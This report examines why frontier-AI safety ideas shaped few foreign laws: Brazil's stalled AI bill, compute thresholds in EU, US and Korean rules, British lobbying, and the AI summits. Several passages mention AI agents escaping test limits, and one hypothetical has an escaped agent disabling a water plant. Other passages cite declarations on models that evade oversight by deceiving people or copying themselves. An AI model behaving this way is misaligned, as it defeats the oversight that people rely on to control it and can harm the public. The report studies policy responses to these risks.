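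The copyright chapter would make developers disclose which protected works they used in training. Authors could refuse permission, and a company that used their work commercially would have to pay them. Research institutions, museums and libraries would have exemptions.

A company that broke the law could be fined up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (about $10 million) per offence. That is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. The regulator could also suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, which would do the company much more harm.

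### Where each part came from

The table compares the main provisions with their closest models.

| Provision | Closest model | Bearing on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | EU AI Act, except for the ban on weapons | None, since the bans cover uses and not a model's capabilities |
| High-risk systems | EU AI Act | Slight, through systems that run critical infrastructure |
| Explanation and human review | Brazil's data protection law of 2018 | None |
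| Compensation for harm | Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 | Slight, since developers could be liable for damage |
| Payment for training data | Demands of Brazilian artists and publishers | Raises the cost of training, for reasons unrelated to safety |
| Fines | Data protection law of 2018, with the same ceiling | Slight |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Act | Direct, but the developer does its own tests |

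Some of the bill's ideas, such as human review of automated decisions, were debated in Brazil before most legislators had heard of language models. The data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, and Congress wanted a human to do the review. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019, and the AI bill would restore it for high-risk systems. The data protection law borrowed heavily from the European one, however, so even the parts of the bill with Brazilian origins are partly European.

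Scholars call this the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms apply them everywhere or other governments copy them. Brazil was a case of copying. The European proposal was not yet in force, so the jurists were emulating Europe more than learning from its results.

The bill's ban on autonomous weapons has no counterpart in the EU AI Act, which does not cover military uses. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against such weapons since 2015, but Brazilian diplomats have also long supported a UN treaty on them, so the American campaign is at most one of several possible sources. Because the bill exempts AI built solely for national defence, the ban would apply mainly to the police and private owners.

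### The articles on general-purpose models

Senators added the provisions closest to AI safety concerns after the jurists had finished. These would require developers of general-purpose or generative models to assess their models' risks, including any systemic risk. If a model posed systemic risk, its developer would have to document its tests, the foreseeable dangers and the dangers it could not remove before selling access in Brazil.

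The EU had created the same category a little earlier, also in response to ChatGPT. Systemic risk in the EU AI Act extends to public safety, and the preamble mentions help with weapons, models that copy themselves and problems of human control. The Brazilian senators copied the category without this part, which would have interested American advocates most, and defined systemic risk as a significant effect on individual and social fundamental rights. A regulator could stretch that definition to cover a catastrophe, since life is a fundamental right, but the bill has no provision on loss of control.

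The bill does poorly against those advocates' four demands. It would require tests before release for some models, but developers would run the tests themselves, and independent auditors would not have to check the results. The regulator could suspend a system as a penalty for breaking the law, which goes further than anything in the White House Accord, but developers would not need to obtain a licence first. Nothing in the bill prepares for a joint pause. The bill also exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke out of an internal test in July 2026.

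Newer proposals in Congress have even less to do with frontier AI. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on AI and consumers that covers transparency, human review, deletion of personal data and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports that the same committee later approved a bill to apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use. Two other bills from 2026 concern AI in government and the use of AI to monitor men who have attacked women.

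### Who lobbied

Brazilian civil society came to AI through privacy, consumer protection and internet regulation. Data Privacy Brasil, for example, grew out of a data protection school founded in 2018 and a digital rights association. In September 2025 it submitted its proposals to the Chamber's special committee on AI in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of several dozen digital rights organisations, also campaigned for strong individual rights.

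Musicians, authors and publishers focused on copyright and kept it under discussion after the Senate vote. In August 2026 an advisory council of Congress debated whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for their material, according to *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) from Senado Notícias, the Senate's news service. Experts and government representatives at the debate wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*). Trade unions had a stake in the bill's provisions on work.

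Business groups wanted lighter obligations. The guest list for one Senate hearing on how to classify risk included the Brazilian software association ABES, a consultant to the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, and a start-up founder, according to Senado Federal. It also included the director of Conselho Digital, an association whose members include Google and Meta. American technology companies have often worked through associations like these, so their own part in the lobbying is hard to measure.

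In the Chamber, the special committee's members began with the concerns of business. Capital Digital (2025) lists their requests for hearings. The first was about competitiveness and innovation, and it named the National Confederation of Industry, the Brazilian AI association ABRIA, the central bank, the export agency and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The next was about the difficulties companies would have complying with the bill. That August FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, published a study of the bill's effects on companies, in which it asked for clear rules that would promote innovation without compromising security and fundamental rights.

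None of these organisations works mainly on catastrophic risk. A group with that focus may have written to a deputy or spoken at one of the twelve hearings the committee held between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). If one took part earlier, in the Senate, it had little effect on the text. The best-organised groups in this debate, the natural partners for a boomerang campaign, wanted things such as protection from biased decisions or payment for songs.

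### The missed dates

The Senate took until 17 March 2025 to send the bill to the Chamber, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). By then Pacheco was no longer president of the Senate, so the bill had lost its most powerful sponsor. The special committee held hearings, then travelled to Fortaleza for a seminar in November, which two of the Chamber's advisers summarised in *Informação Técnica*.

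Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the committee's rapporteur, agreed that Ribeiro would deliver his report on 19 May 2026 and the whole Chamber would vote on 27 May. They missed both dates. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

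Motta tried again in June, hoping for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the whole Chamber by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June, he ruled out a vote that week. Motta said Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda and talks with the Senate were continuing (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate's agreement matters because senators would have to vote again on any changes.

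By mid-July legislators had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reported that the bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it. It contrasted the Brazilian debate with the September meeting at which, it said, Trump and Xi had dismissed AI regulation. The contrast shows awareness of the international argument, but Congress did not speed up after the laboratory leaders' appeals.

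On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess begins on 23 December. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) lists the 2027 budget among his priorities. The same day deputies gave urgent status to 16 bills, including one on taxing data-centre services. By 6 December they had not voted on the AI bill.

### President Lula's bill and the data protection authority

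Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose a law that creates a federal agency or gives it new duties. Pacheco, a senator, had proposed a national system of AI regulators with the data protection authority, the ANPD, at its centre. A company fined by the ANPD could therefore have asked the Supreme Court to strike down the regulator's powers. In December 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a separate bill to create the system, known as the SIA, and make the ANPD its coordinator.

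The ANPD has meanwhile set up a regulatory sandbox, in which selected companies test AI products under its supervision. According to TozziniFreire, the three participants are Synapse AI, which manages railway traffic in real time, Prevvine, which makes a medical assistant, and Metatext, which sells a platform for securing autonomous agents. They began on 18 March 2026, and the scheme runs until the end of the year. Metatext's product, meant to stop outsiders from hijacking companies' agents, comes closest to AI safety, but the ANPD is learning to supervise a Brazilian firm's software and has no access to unreleased models from developers in California or Hangzhou.

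Other regulators have made rules for their own fields. A Federal Council of Medicine resolution that took effect in August lets doctors use AI only as support and forbids AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. The telecommunications agency requires the companies it supervises to follow eight principles, including reliability and non-discrimination. The electoral court applied its own AI rules to the 2026 campaign. Each measure addresses a problem that might otherwise have prompted calls for a general law.

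### Which explanation fits the delay

The constitutional dispute explains part of the slow progress in 2025, when deputies had good reason to wait for President Lula's bill. It explains much less of the later delay, because that bill offered a solution five months before the first missed vote. TozziniFreire considers that the bill complicated matters by giving deputies two texts to reconcile, but deputies who badly wanted a law could have reconciled them in five months.

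Elections match the timing of the delay better. Deputies campaign in their home states from August of an election year, and few want to settle a dispute between singers and software companies just before asking both for support. The Senate's vote had slipped in a similar way, from July 2024 to December, with municipal elections in between. But senators passed the bill about two months after the first round of those elections. Two months after the first round in 2026, deputies still had not voted, so elections cannot be the whole explanation either.

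Industry pressure is harder to judge because the companies affected want different things. On 3 December the Chamber passed a government bill to restrain the market power of large digital platforms. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara aprova projeto dos mercados digitais para regular big techs* (2026) compared its approach with the EU's. The bill could apply to Meta, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. Deputies were evidently willing to vote against the wishes of American technology companies, even under trade pressure from Washington.

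That bill applies only to groups with annual revenue above 5 billion reais in Brazil or 50 billion worldwide. The AI bill would also impose duties on Brazilian banks, hospitals, manufacturers and start-ups, which have allies in every party. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a business newspaper, warned in May that a law meant to provide predictability could create uncertainty instead if deputies kept the Senate's text. Opposition from domestic business therefore explains the delay better than opposition from Silicon Valley, though the same lobbyists often represent both.

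Copyright is probably the hardest remaining disagreement to resolve. Legislators can soften an impact assessment until both sides tolerate it, but there is no similar compromise on whether companies must pay for training data. Ribeiro could move copyright into a separate bill. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that he has already kept incentives for data centres out of the AI bill while asking Congress to give them priority. If he separated copyright too, artists would lose their best chance of payment, and their supporters might vote against the rest of the AI bill.

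The most likely explanation is that copyright and the cost to Brazilian firms kept deputies from agreeing, the need for a deal with the Senate made any compromise harder, and the election made it easy to wait. Public worry about AI is high in Brazil, but it gave deputies little reason to hurry. Neither Motta nor TozziniFreire listed disagreement about frontier models among the reasons for the delay. American advocates did not cause the delay, and they had little to lose from it because the bill would have brought them little.

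A new Chamber takes office on 1 February 2027. The bill will survive because the Chamber's rules protect bills from the Senate, but the special committee will dissolve and deputies will have to decide how to start again. Voters also elected two-thirds of the Senate in October, so the new senators may not honor an understanding reached with the old ones. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reported that Ribeiro argued in Lisbon in June for a "living law". If that means leaving details for regulators to update, the ANPD might one day decide what counts as systemic risk. A scientist with evidence about dangerous models would then gain more by persuading its staff than by persuading 513 deputies.

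## Did American ideas shape the laws of Europe, Britain, Japan and South Korea?

American advocates ought to find their easiest foreign audience among close partners of the United States. A British or Japanese minister can call the head of an American AI laboratory, and European and Korean scientists publish with American colleagues. If American ideas about AI safety had not influenced these countries' rules, they would be unlikely to influence India's or Brazil's. The clearest sign of influence is the use of computing-power thresholds. In EU law, the systemic-risk category that Brazilian senators copied depends partly on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and American and Korean rules draw a similar line. However, the decision to regulate AI at all had other causes in each place.

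### One number in four documents

Lawmakers who want extra duties for the most dangerous models have to say which models those are. Nobody can measure a model's danger before it exists, so several governments have instead used training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) defines as basic calculations between two numbers, such as additions or multiplications.

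A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. The threshold is a total number of operations, but people often mistake it for a speed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, for example, describes the Korean threshold as a number of operations per second. Reaching 10²⁶ operations every second would take 250 billion of these chips, so on that reading the rule would apply to nobody.

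| Document | Threshold | Training that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | No rule on fine-tuning | Developer reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | More than 10²⁵ | All training before release, including fine-tuning | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it |
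| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Original training and later fine-tuning | Large developers publish a safety framework; all report serious incidents |
| South Korea's enforcement decree, January 2026 | At least 10²⁶ | Cumulative total | Risk management throughout the system's life |

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the American order left unclear whether fine-tuning counts toward its compute threshold, while the EU counts it, along with the computing used to make synthetic training data. A developer that spends 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations on initial training and 10²⁴ on fine-tuning therefore exceeds the EU threshold, though neither stage would do so alone.

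Compute is a rough guide to danger because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. The EU allows for this in two ways. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, according to Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the threshold should change with the technology, but the threshold had not changed by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to an update. Some experts want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which adds that no government has the technical means to independently check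 the compute totals developers report.

### Copying or a shared source

California's legislators clearly borrowed from the American order. Both texts refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and two drafters would be very unlikely to choose that wording independently.

The European case is less clear. Negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, about six weeks after President Biden signed his order, so they could have copied it. But they chose a figure ten times lower. The American threshold was meant for future models, whereas the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the EU's was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model and already on sale, at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

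A shared source is more likely. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had offered 10²⁶ operations as an example of such a threshold. Anderljung worked at a research centre in Oxford, and his co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, academics and think-tank researchers. Officials in Washington and Brussels were reading the same small literature, which was as much British as American, and much of it came from people worried about catastrophic risk.

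South Korea seems to have combined the two versions, taking the American figure and the European idea of a cumulative total. The science ministry openly looked abroad, saying that its draft decree balanced "global regulatory trends" against the realities of Korean industry, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. It also had a domestic reason to prefer the higher figure, since Korean companies trained much smaller models than the leading American companies did.

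The ministry published that draft decree in September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked Biden's order and a few weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. Washington was not pressing Seoul to adopt the idea, and some American lobbying there opposed it. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, called compute thresholds "blunt", and CCIA (2025), a trade association for American technology companies, listed "serious concerns" about other parts of the draft. An idea that American safety researchers had helped to develop thus became Korean law after their own government had dropped it.

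### Europe had already decided to regulate

Most of the EU's AI Act is hard to credit to American influence, because Europe acted first. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) recounts, nineteen months before ChatGPT and almost two years before the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, much as European law already did for machinery and medical devices.

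It does not cover the chapter on general-purpose models. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament added that chapter later in response to ChatGPT and similar models. ChatGPT was American, but its release was a product launch, not an advocacy campaign, and it alarmed legislators in many countries at once.

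The Future of Life Institute had noticed the gap earlier. In August 2021 it told the Commission that the law should cover general-purpose systems, and it lobbied in Brussels throughout the negotiations. It also runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, the website where many people read the Act. After the institute published its pause letter in March 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied publicly. They called parts of the letter alarmist but shared its central worry and promised rules for very powerful AI. Their reply is unusually direct evidence that drafters had read an American appeal and taken it seriously. However, the Parliament's lead negotiators had circulated draft duties for general-purpose models about a week before the letter came out, so the letter may have added urgency but was not the source of the idea.

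Lobbying against the binding rules nearly removed them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, two start-ups that built such models, had argued against strict duties, while safety groups and scientists urged governments to keep them. The final text was lighter than the Parliament had wanted, but still binding. Safety groups probably deserve some credit for the chapter's survival and its focus on systemic risk, but the chapter existed in the first place because of ChatGPT.

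The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Signatories are expected to test for risks including loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, in many cases with outside evaluators. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so he is the best-documented example of someone bringing AI safety concerns into European rules. Under these rules, Europe comes closer to three of the advocates' four demands than the United States does, although nothing in the Act prepares for a joint pause.

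The part of the Act closest to American worries kept its timetable, but the part with the deepest European roots was delayed. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028, a year late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), as updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason. In a press notice, *AI Act* (2026), the Parliament said the changes would help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the changes mostly cosmetic and complained that Brussels had only bought itself time.

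### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to Baker Botts. The act, which both promotes and regulates the AI industry, came into force on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes it as following the EU's law and a Colorado law on high-risk AI. Colorado's law deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so even this American precedent has little to do with catastrophic risk.

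The safety duties for models above 10²⁶ operations are the exception. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and protect its users. Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reports that officials called this the first such law in the world. The claim holds only for individual countries, because the EU's duties had applied for more than five months by then. The penalties are very mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) and a promised grace period of at least a year. The Act makes developers responsible for managing their own risks and doesn't assign an outside evaluator to check that they do.

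Japan chose a lighter approach. In May 2025 its parliament passed an AI promotion law aimed at making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with it. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law contains no fines, no compute threshold and no duty to test a model before release. Japan had founded an AI safety institute in February 2024, a few months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. The timing suggests emulation, although the institute has published practical guides to testing. Japan's close ties with Washington evidently did not lead it to adopt American advocates' demands.

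### A British testing institute without a frontier law

Britain has gone furthest in testing frontier models, but it has no law that requires the tests. Rishi Sunak's government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's expertise but noted that it is not a regulator and sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to examine a model, to verify a company's safety claims or to stop a release. Those three powers closely match three of the American demands.

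Much of the lobbying in Westminster has come from ControlAI. It began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff briefing politicians. By May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed its statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About half of the members who met ControlAI and had not already supported it went on to sign. In March a group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. The article discloses that it was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI.

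Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings with industry about AI and roughly one with ControlAI. Companies were talking to the people who write government bills, while ControlAI was talking mostly to backbenchers.

ControlAI's statement opens by citing Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, a phrase from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. An American text therefore reached British legislators through a British group, and some of them drew conclusions the text did not call for. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, said success would include serious investment in British AI as well as recognition of superintelligence as a threat.

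On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill appeared on the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the letter came a day before Amodei's essay, so neither American event could have prompted the bill. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Coxon's resignation later added to the pressure, as did reports of AI agents attacking government websites abroad.

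Ministers responded first to the accidents. On 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament that agents had escaped their limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). He announced £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to such incidents, but no bill on frontier AI. A few weeks later he argued that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he was overstating the law, since a developer could buy licences for its data.

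Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and proposed four principles: control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, as Amodei had proposed in September. The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) also records that he had talked to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some of them had told him intervention was needed. "This intervention you are hearing today has come from those conversations," he said. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier.

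Few heads of government have credited a foreign company's warning so openly, and by the test of carriers this is the strongest case of influence from the 2026 campaign. But there were other influences. Burnham also credited other leaders and the AI Security Institute, which had just written to him that AI might outrun people's ability to control it. He mentioned a recent cyberattack on the welfare department and said Britain had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Commons committee had published similar recommendations twelve days earlier.

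The laboratories' warnings changed Britain's diplomacy. Burnham wants other governments to agree on safeguards during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that this would come before any dedicated British law. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release. He said Britain might lose access to the models if it passed such a law alone. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) added that officials feared that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems. The institute's closeness to the laboratories gives British ministers better evidence of the danger than almost any other government has, but also a reason not to legislate.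 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, disagreed with Reynolds and said Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

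## Can diplomacy carry one country's concern to others?

Britain's prime minister wants to raise the issue of AI safeguards at the G20 before passing a law at home, so he is counting on diplomacy to win over governments that American campaigners have not. A minister gives up nothing by signing a statement that AI is dangerous. Promising to test models costs money and annoys companies, and promising to let foreigners check the tests costs more still. Since 2023, governments have often signed statements about AI's dangers but have seldom made either promise.

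### Four summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together in May 2023. Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, he announced the AI safety summit that Britain would host at Bletchley Park. Sunak had therefore heard American warnings in person before he announced the summit, though he also wanted Britain to take a leading role.

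In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. They named misuse and problems of control as risks, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made a mild commitment to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and each country could regulate in its own way.

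At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, fewer of the large AI powers signed a much more specific text. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two severe risks in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers accepted a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of such models, which is close to the American demand for outside auditors. India signed, but China and Brazil did not. One Chinese company, Zhipu, did join fifteen others in making voluntary safety commitments at the same summit.

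The ministers in Seoul also planned to work out the level at which a model's risk becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. That summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention any such proposals. Its signatories gave safety one short paragraph, in which they praised the two earlier summits and promised more work on transparency and "information integrity", which concerns false or manipulated content. Most of the rest is about access to AI, energy, jobs and development.

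Business Standard (2025) reported that China, India and Brazil signed the Paris summit's statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The American and British reasons were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

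The fourth summit's declaration, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its paragraph on "secure and trusted AI" recommends voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Endorsements rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States and Britain joined this time. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called the meeting "a decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI.

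| Summit | Strongest wording on frontier risk | United States | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | "Severe risks", including models that evade oversight | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Refused | Signed | Signed | Signed |
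| Delhi, February 2026 | None | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Trump's return to office explains the American refusal in Paris, but the agenda had begun to change before then. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, the leaders in Seoul put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and their declaration called the French meeting an "AI Action Summit". The host countries strongly influenced this change. France wanted investment and open models, and India wanted wide use of AI. The Delhi text's preference for voluntary measures matches the guidelines India adopted the previous November.

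Summit texts are also a poor guide to what their signatories do at home. India signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul when it had no plans for an AI law, then began preparing one soon after hosting a summit devoted to voluntary measures. Brazil's government signed a text on catastrophic harm, but a year later its senators left that harm out of their definition of systemic risk.

China is the most interesting case, because TC260 first described loss of control ten months after the Bletchley summit. The summit's declaration may have made the subject respectable for officials. But no public document connects the declaration with TC260's framework, and the two involved different parts of the government. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to Bletchley, while TC260 reports to the internet regulator.

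### Trump and Xi

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, three weeks before Anthropic called for a way to pause. In mid-July the two governments were still preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

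By September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published two days after Amodei's essay. American advocates were partly responsible, as were the summer's accidents, which had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

The two governments agreed to much less than the advocates had asked for. After a three-day summit in Washington, they said on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

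Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in Shanghai and shuts down a water plant in Texas. American officials might take this for a Chinese attack and retaliate. They probably wouldn't retaliate if a Chinese official called within the hour, explained the escape and shared the details needed to stop the agent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis. Both countries kept building missiles, and an incident channel likewise wouldn't make AI accidents less likely.

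During the UN General Assembly that week, Gold described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. Xi benefited from the contrast, but his foreign ministry had just dismissed the proposed slowdown as fearmongering, and he offered no limit on Chinese training. As long as Trump was refusing to cooperate, Xi could call for cooperation with little risk of having to follow through.

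Trump's position was unclear. Three days after agreeing to the incident channel, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, he again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that Trump also said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition.

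The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the clearest account of what they agreed. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both sides wanted a human involved before any major military operation. This extends the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to other large uses of force, so the idea originated before the 2026 campaign. It meets none of the advocates' four demands, because a laboratory could keep the promise and still train a model that copies itself. Bessent did not explain how either country would check whether a human had really approved a strike.

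He said that competition with China would continue despite the deal, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Because chip controls can slow Chinese developers without Beijing's consent, American officials who trust them to work have less reason to offer China a joint pause. The controls also give Chinese officials who resent them less reason to accept one. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain relations. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

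### The organisation in Shanghai

China has also built its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Anthropic's call came almost a year later, so the American campaign cannot have prompted the proposal. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the next day.

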